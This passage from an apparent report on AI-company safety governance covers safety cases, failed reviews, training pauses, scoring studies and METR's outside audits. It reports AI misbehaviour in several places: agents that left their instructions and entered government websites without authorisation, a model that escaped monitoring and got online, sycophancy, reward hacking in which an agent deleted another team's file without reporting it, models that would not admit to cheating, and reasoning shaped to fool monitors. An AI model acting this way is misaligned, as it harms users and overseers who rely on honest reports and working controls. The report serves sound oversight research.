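A different staff member then looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond to it. This counters the tendency to look for reassuring evidence, which Haddon-Cave warned about after the loss of the Nimrod.

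The safety case then goes to a research head or vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to half of dangerous runs and a tenth of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 10% |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 3% |
| Any one of three can veto | 88% | 27% |

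Giving each reviewer a veto stops many more dangerous runs, but also more safe ones. As with repeated tests, the benefit shrinks if the reviewers make the same mistakes, which they probably will when all three read the same document. The dissenting report may matter as much as the vetoes, because it gives the reviewers a second source of evidence.

Reviewers also have to be willing to use their veto. A chief scientist who stops an expensive run will face annoyed colleagues and may be proved wrong. OpenAI's answer is to hold the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also reports. This gives those leaders a personal reason to take the safety case seriously. However, a research head can be both in charge of a run and one of its three reviewers, which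 leaves two reviewers with more distance from it.

The guidelines continue to apply after approval. If staff do not acknowledge a serious alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Staff should have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. They should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs have gone, because developers use models to write training data and to score other models. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them.

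The duty to write a safety case is procedural. The automatic pause is closer to an if-then commitment, but an unanswered alert triggers it instead of a capability threshold. Its advantage over most thresholds is that nobody has to decide that the model is dangerous. The run stops even if people are asleep, busy or reluctant to act.

OpenAI had already begun to work this way. In August it adopted a rule that a process flagged by an alert stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, the company described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also order a research process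 to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). An outside auditor could test all of these promises by triggering a false alert and timing the response.

#### Doubts about safety cases

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If permission to proceed depended on safety cases, reviewers would have to rely on judgment without clear principles while under great pressure to let work continue, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that blocking only dangerous releases may come too late and leaves other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

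OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the last objection because they apply during training. The first objection is harder to answer, because the argument that a model will behave well depends on tests it may recognise and monitoring it may evade. The parts of a safety case about containment are easier to verify, because testers can attack a sealed environment and see whether it holds. Reviewers would be wise to give those parts more weight.

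Dissent also depends on people feeling safe to express it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They deny leaking to the press or working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But even a justified dismissal can discourage staff from writing dissenting reports if they can't tell what conduct the company punished.

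David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and wrote in *The Atlantic* that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's view deserves weight because few people have seen more of these reviews from the inside. It suggests that adding another document to a rushed process may achieve little.

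### Reviews that failed

#### The Bing test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such releases beforehand, but Microsoft ran the test without its approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it had used GPT-4 in a small test, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

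The reviewers knew nothing about the model's behaviour in the test because nobody had asked them to review it. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, in which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

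Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in the Musk trial about the test. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents and have processes "we know are being followed reliably" (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). This is the strongest reason to care about a missed review that did little harm, because a company that skips review for a harmless model cannot know in advance that the next one will be harmless too.

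The trial also concerned a second missed review. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed to go to the safety board (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (Piedmont Exedra). Schizer was assuming that the lawyer's facts were true, so his testimony is not evidence for them, but Murati's is, because she worked directly with Altman.

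In both cases, people could release a model without the safety board's agreement, and the board depended on those same people to tell it what needed review. A technical lock would be more reliable. If the system that releases models to users required the board's electronic approval, skipping the review would take deliberate effort and leave a record.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive feelings. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

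Unlike the Bing test, this update had gone through review. OpenAI described the evidence its reviewers had in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were mostly worried about changes in tone. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

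The favourable numbers and the update itself both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this had weakened the signals limiting sycophancy. People often like flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was bound to miss the fault. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval, and the reviewers had no rule for how much weight to give them.

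OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. This is sensible, but it relies on reviewers being willing to stop a launch over a vague concern. The case also supports the argument that a broad review can find risks no threshold covers. The testers did notice something, even though the Preparedness Framework had no threshold for flattery. The review failed when the company decided what to do about what they had noticed.

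#### xAI's prompt change

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the *system prompt* of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, so no reviewer had assessed it.

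xAI already had reason to know that its process was weak. In February, an employee had changed the prompt without approval so that Grok ignored sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent staff from changing them without review, and to have a team watch its answers at all hours.

These measures were stronger than a reminder to follow the rules, but they covered only part of the problem. For about 16 hours in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to a change in other code that fed into the chatbot. AI developers therefore have to control changes to the surrounding code as well as to the prompts.

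A former xAI engineer has since sued the company, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). No court has ruled on the claim yet.

### Pauses, delays and withdrawals

The table lists publicly known cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a leading developer paused training, postponed or cancelled a release, or withdrew a model.

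| When | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws its GPT-4o update | Incident |
| May 2025 | Meta postpones its largest Llama model, Behemoth | Management's discretion, over weak performance |
| June 2025 | OpenAI postpones its open-weight model | Management's discretion, to pursue a research result |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones the same model again | Review, for more safety tests |
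| By May 2026 | OpenAI delays two releases at its board committee's formal request | Review |
| June 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | Government order |
| 2026 | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Government request |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and holds its largest run | Incident and possible threshold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Incident |
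| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Review |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic postpones the general release of new models | Review, which found misuse filters below standard |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic limits its own staff's use of a new model | Review, with testing unfinished |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Management's discretion |

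Only one of these decisions followed from a capability threshold, and an incident also contributed to it. Reviews account for more of the delays than thresholds do. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold led to new safeguards in 2025 but no announced delay, because much of the work was already done. The list probably leaves out many short delays, since companies rarely announce that a model is late when outsiders didn't know the planned date.

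#### The government order

The clearest outside intervention came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the episode and argues that the government now in effect licenses such models. The case is a poor measure of Anthropic's safety commitments because the withdrawal was not voluntary, but it shows that a government can quickly take a leading model off the market, even without a law written for the purpose.

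#### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August, OpenAI stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to the break-in and to Astra's possible Critical rating. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

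OpenAI still had not published a standard for Critical models when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising its safeguards. The pause gave staff time to install monitoring and strengthen containment, but outsiders can't tell whether the restart came too soon.

A few weeks later OpenAI paused again, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The second pause suggests that the August measures had not solved the problem, but it could also mean that better monitoring was finding behaviour that had previously gone unnoticed.

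#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. This is the best public example of a review changing a release, because the model was finished, the concerns came from the company's own researchers, and no public incident involving the model forced the decision.

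Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but wanted more evidence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight so that such choices do not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's said OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

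A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Seven weeks is long enough to retrain a model's behaviour, but a better score on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would not prove that the cause of those failures was gone. Barez warned of this and wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

#### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. Press reports differed on what the company was delaying. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that it was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it was delaying a model's public release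 and limiting employees' use of it.

The six-week delay is to training, but Johnson's article appears to have merged it with two other decisions that Amodei's essay describes. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had "also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both passages describe past decisions about existing models, whereas pretraining had not yet begun on the model affected by the six-week delay.

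The two earlier decisions are better evidence about Anthropic's reviews than the training delay is, because staff compared the classifiers with a standard, found that they fell short, and held back the models. No specific incident or concern prompted the training delay. Amodei presented it as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles that Amodei wants to see in law. The delay may still improve safety, since Anthropic plans to use the time to strengthen security and alignment. It will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, though Anthropic alone will judge whether it is.

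### What a delay shows

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also says its pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

A delay sometimes costs a company less than it appears to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, eleven days after they began trading. One day's price can move for many reasons, and Amodei's essay covered many other topics, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. A reputation for caution can also attract customers and staff. Amodei argues that good practices spread this way, because companies copy whatever helps a rival recruit. If so, a delay can help both safety and business, which makes it weaker evidence of how much profit a company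 would give up for safety.

Not every delay in the table was about safety. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta postponed Behemoth in 2025 after engineers struggled to make it much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave two different reasons for postponing its open-weight model within about a month. In June, Altman wrote that researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July, he wrote that the company needed more time for safety tests. The second reason is plausible, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. But an outsider who saw only that the release was late could not have known which reason applied.

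Even when a developer delays a model for safety reasons, the delay can result from either a good review or an unsafe model.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious fault | 20 | 40 |
| Share of faulty models that review catches | 80% | 40% |
| Models delayed | 16 | 16 |
| Faulty models released | 4 | 24 |

Both developers delay 16 models, but B releases six times as many faulty ones. B builds worse models, which increases its delays, and has a worse review, which reduces them. Ranking the developers by how often they delay would therefore put them level. If A improved its training so that only 10 models had a serious fault, it would delay half as many and might look less careful.

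Outsiders can therefore learn more from the reasons for a delay than from its length. A delay is better evidence of a working review if the company set the standard beforehand, disclosed which test the model failed, and later published results showing that a changed model passed. Anthropic's hold on releases partly meets the first condition, because the company had a standard for its classifiers, although Amodei's account gives no figures. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra partly meets the second, because the company described the kind of behaviour that worried its staff. No public information shows that the two delays requested by Kolter's committee met any of the three conditions.

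Both companies now want rules that would make such decisions less voluntary. Amodei proposes that the law block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI proposes that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits, but it has not settled where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. Each company would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals, so these proposals are weaker evidence of caution than a delay that one company accepts alone. But they would add a fixed condition to reviews that now depend on the judgment of a few executives.

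## Safety documents and the outside checks on them

Outsiders learn about most safety reviews at AI companies from documents the companies write. Besides its safety framework, a company usually publishes a *system card* with each new model, giving the model's test results and describing its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes *risk reports* on the overall danger from its models. It introduced these reports when it dropped its general promise to pause.

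These documents help outsiders to judge a company only if they are accurate.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, show how much a detailed system card can reveal. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed about their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version of the model that it released, which matters because further training can change what a model does. The tests included long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. But Anthropic did not test for chemical risks, although its weapons threshold covered them.

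A careful reader could spot that gap, but could not tell whether staff had got the best possible performance out of the model, or whether they had left out less reassuring results.

Risk reports cover more ground and depend more on internal evidence. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues). The report rated the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

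The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also discloses some lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. In other training, Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to its monitors.

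Anthropic's report includes lapses that a company would probably have left out if it only wanted to advertise its safety. But nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its lapses the report includes.

How far an outsider can check a claim depends mainly on what access the check requires.

| Claim in a safety document | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The company published its report before release | The dates |
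| The released model refuses to help with weapons | Ordinary access to the model, and skill at attacking it |
| The model is below a capability threshold | A version without the usual refusals, and time to get the most out of it |
| Staff monitor AI agents working inside the company | Internal records |
| A thief could not copy the model's weights | Access to the company's security systems |

The easiest claims to check are mostly about procedure. Misuse filters are an exception because independent testers can attack the same filtered model that customers use, without the company's help.

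### Three attempts to score companies

Researchers have tried to turn companies' disclosures into scores. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept a set of promises from 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the text of companies' safety frameworks. The broadest of the three is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

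| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by experts |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) | D- (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

#### The White House commitments

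Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight promises to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. None of the promises set a level of capability at which a company must stop.

Wang and colleagues broke the promises into 30 indicators, using the original wording. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. They didn't use leaks, news reports or outside tests. A company could therefore keep a promise in full and score zero on it because it had published nothing about it.

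Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The three indicators for this promise covered security practices, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. Some companies may have had poor security. Others may have had good security that they didn't want to describe to potential thieves, and a few hardly developed models of their own. Whatever the reasons for the low scores, the public had almost no way of knowing whether companies were keeping this promise.

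The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The automated part of the search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a practice that was already in place could earn a point. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did because of a commitment, which would help separate its effect from what they would have done anyway.

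The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, received the six highest scores, all at least 60%. These companies are large and publish a lot, so they would probably have done well on a measure of disclosure whether or not they were safer.

#### The text of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against standards taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

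| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The median scores for governance, which is mostly procedural, and for thresholds are about equally low, but their scores in the last column are far apart. A company could write much better governance procedures by copying its rivals, but its thresholds would still be rather weak because nobody has written good ones. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

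A strong framework, by their standard, would state the probability and severity of harm the company accepts. It would pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and show why that protection keeps the risk within the limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. This vagueness makes it "difficult to predict company decisions" from the frameworks.

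Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This weakens one of the main arguments for procedures, that they can catch dangers no threshold covers. A broad review might still find such a danger, as when OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off about GPT-4o, but few companies promise such a review in their frameworks.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%.

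Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether anyone kept it. A company could quickly raise its score by adding paragraphs to its framework. A low score is more informative, since a company with firm rules for pausing would probably include them in its framework.

#### The AI Safety Index

The index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas.

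Some of the evidence concerns how models behave, including the safety test results and companies' records of serious incidents in the Current Harms area. Much of the rest concerns what companies disclose. Five of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing area record whether a company signed or submitted something, such as the EU's code of practice or the institute's own survey. xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions but did not answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey probably explains only part of the fall, because the panel had other complaints about xAI, including that nothing connected its thresholds to decisions about release.

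The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out spending on model weight security because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues found the same gap, so a company with poor security could do well in both studies.

The index also concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements differ so much from the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a judgment about public messaging, and the panel did not compare commitments with safety outcomes. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause.

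Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That could make the grades harsh for every company, but it gives the panel less reason to favour one large developer over another. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

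Anthropic ranked first in both the index and the framework study, but this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be. The institute based its Safety Frameworks area on SaferAI's list of indicators and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. Its panel graded separately, but both rankings rest partly on a shared reading of the same documents.

### Do higher scores go with better behaviour?

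To test whether a score predicts behaviour, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the companies. The AI security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, provides several such measures. One of its tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work.

The test has 25 scenarios, and each version of a scenario runs five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The table lists the rate for one recent model from each developer alongside that developer's grades in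 the index.

| Developer | Overall index score | Safety Frameworks | Governance | Model tested | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The two rankings are similar, and the index came out months before Gray Swan's results, so it could not have been influenced by them. A *rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a developer's places in the two rankings, and *n* is the number of developers, the formula is

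ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Anthropic and OpenAI each differ by one place, and the other two do not differ. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when it comes from four developers, because they can finish in only 24 orders. One order matches the index exactly and three more give a correlation of 0.8, so a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. The same correlation across seven developers would be unlikely to arise by chance.

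The result also depends on which model represents each developer.

| Models used | Order, from least cheating to most | Rank correlation | Chance of doing at least as well at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four above | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | 0.8 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash for Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google | 0.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 for Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | 0.4 | 38% |

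Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Google's two models differ by 55 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four developers in the first comparison. Google has one safety framework and one set of governance grades, so these can't explain the difference between its models. A particular model's training seems to affect cheating more than its developer's promises do.

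The index also can't show whether procedures or thresholds are the better predictor. Its Governance area is mostly about company structure and whistleblower protection, while its Safety Frameworks area mixes thresholds with procedures. The institute does not publish separate grades for the indicators within an area. Both areas rank the four developers in the same order, so both give a correlation of 0.8. OpenAI leads one area, Risk Assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. The Risk Assessment ranking fits the cheating rates at least as well as the overall scores do, but with only four developers, a difference of one place is not meaningful.

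#### Other tests give other rankings

Even the order of the top two developers is uncertain. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported how often older models cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Over 475 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. If the runs were independent, the gap could be due to chance. Gray Swan's estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

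Asking the models whether they cheated would not settle the question. The AI Security Institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Google does much better on a different hazard, *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to this, according to Faisal. Someone could therefore find a test to support the claim that the index predicts behaviour, or the claim that it doesn't, so a fair study would have to choose its tests before seeing the results.

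Cheating is also only loosely related to what most safety frameworks promise. A company could have an excellent rule about biological weapons and still produce agents that cut corners on office work. There is some connection, since Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But Gray Swan's tests of misuse safeguards are more relevant, because frameworks usually require misuse filters once a model crosses a weapons threshold. The tests measure how often a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon.

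| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI is ahead of Google here, as it is in the index. Neither set of safeguards would stop a patient attacker for long. If every attempt were independent, someone seeking help with biological weapons would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and Gray Swan's figures don't reflect that a company may close an account after the first few. Still, a threshold commitment would be much weaker if it required a filter to withstand one attempt rather than fifty.

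Gray Swan has ties to the companies it tests. It sells private tests to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. There is no sign that these ties affected the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, publishes its data and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's first place would still be more convincing if a tester with no connection to OpenAI had repeated the tests. That tester would need Gray Swan's cooperation, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

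### Reviewers with inside access

Outsiders cannot check the practices in the lower rows of the first table, such as internal monitoring, through public testing, so a company has to give them access. METR has done more of this work than any other group whose findings are public, and the terms it works under show how such checks operate.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version of the model and a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see, and answered questions about its practices. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report.

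A company needs some control over publication, because a reviewer might otherwise reveal a security weakness by accident. But the right to approve a whole report also lets a company block critical reviews. If companies did this, the published reviews would be too favourable on average, and readers could not correct for the missing ones. There is no evidence that OpenAI blocked or softened this report. A narrower rule would let the company remove only specified kinds of information and let the reviewer say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

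METR already does the second part in some of its work. In February and March 2026, it examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A reader who trusts METR then knows that no other omission from the public report would change its conclusions.

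Payment is less of a problem for METR than it was for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose and paid them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it still needs companies to invite it. A company that disliked a review could decline the next one, which gives a reviewer some reason to be gentle. METR can avoid relying on an invitation only when anyone can download a model's weights. For example, it tested DeepSeek-R1 without the Chinese developer's involvement, but it learned nothing from this about what happens inside the company.

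#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports have had the most thorough outside checking. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using published research and its own measurements of the model (METR, 2026). METR also received unpublished evidence, including a non-public version of the report, so it could check Anthropic's public statements against what the company knew internally.

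Reviewers can also get a document changed. In May, METR reviewed the argument about the risk from automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, and in the second it anticipated changes by Anthropic to the report. METR promised a further update if the published changes affected its opinion. Such a review checks the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of greater safety, because a company can correct an argument without adding a safeguard.

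The most informative review so far came in October 2026, when METR examined the section of the August report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

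After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version therefore supported roughly the right conclusion about the overall risk but made one of the main safeguards look better than it was. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. It also chose to show the examples to a critic, which a company trying to hide a weakness probably would not have done.

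None of the three scoring studies could have found this problem, because the weakness was in evidence that only an outside reviewer with access could see. A long and candid risk report earns credit for transparency, and the index's panel praised Anthropic for its openness. But if a company that publishes this much can leave readers with too good an impression of its monitoring, companies that publish less and admit no reviewers could have larger problems or none, and readers couldn't tell which from their documents.

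METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models improve, because a risk that is low only because models lack an ability rises as they gain it. Effective safeguards might keep the risk low even then. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, including Claude Fable 5.2. Each one needs a new argument that the risk is low, and that argument will be weaker if the monitoring has not improved.

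## Incident reporting and what happened to early warnings

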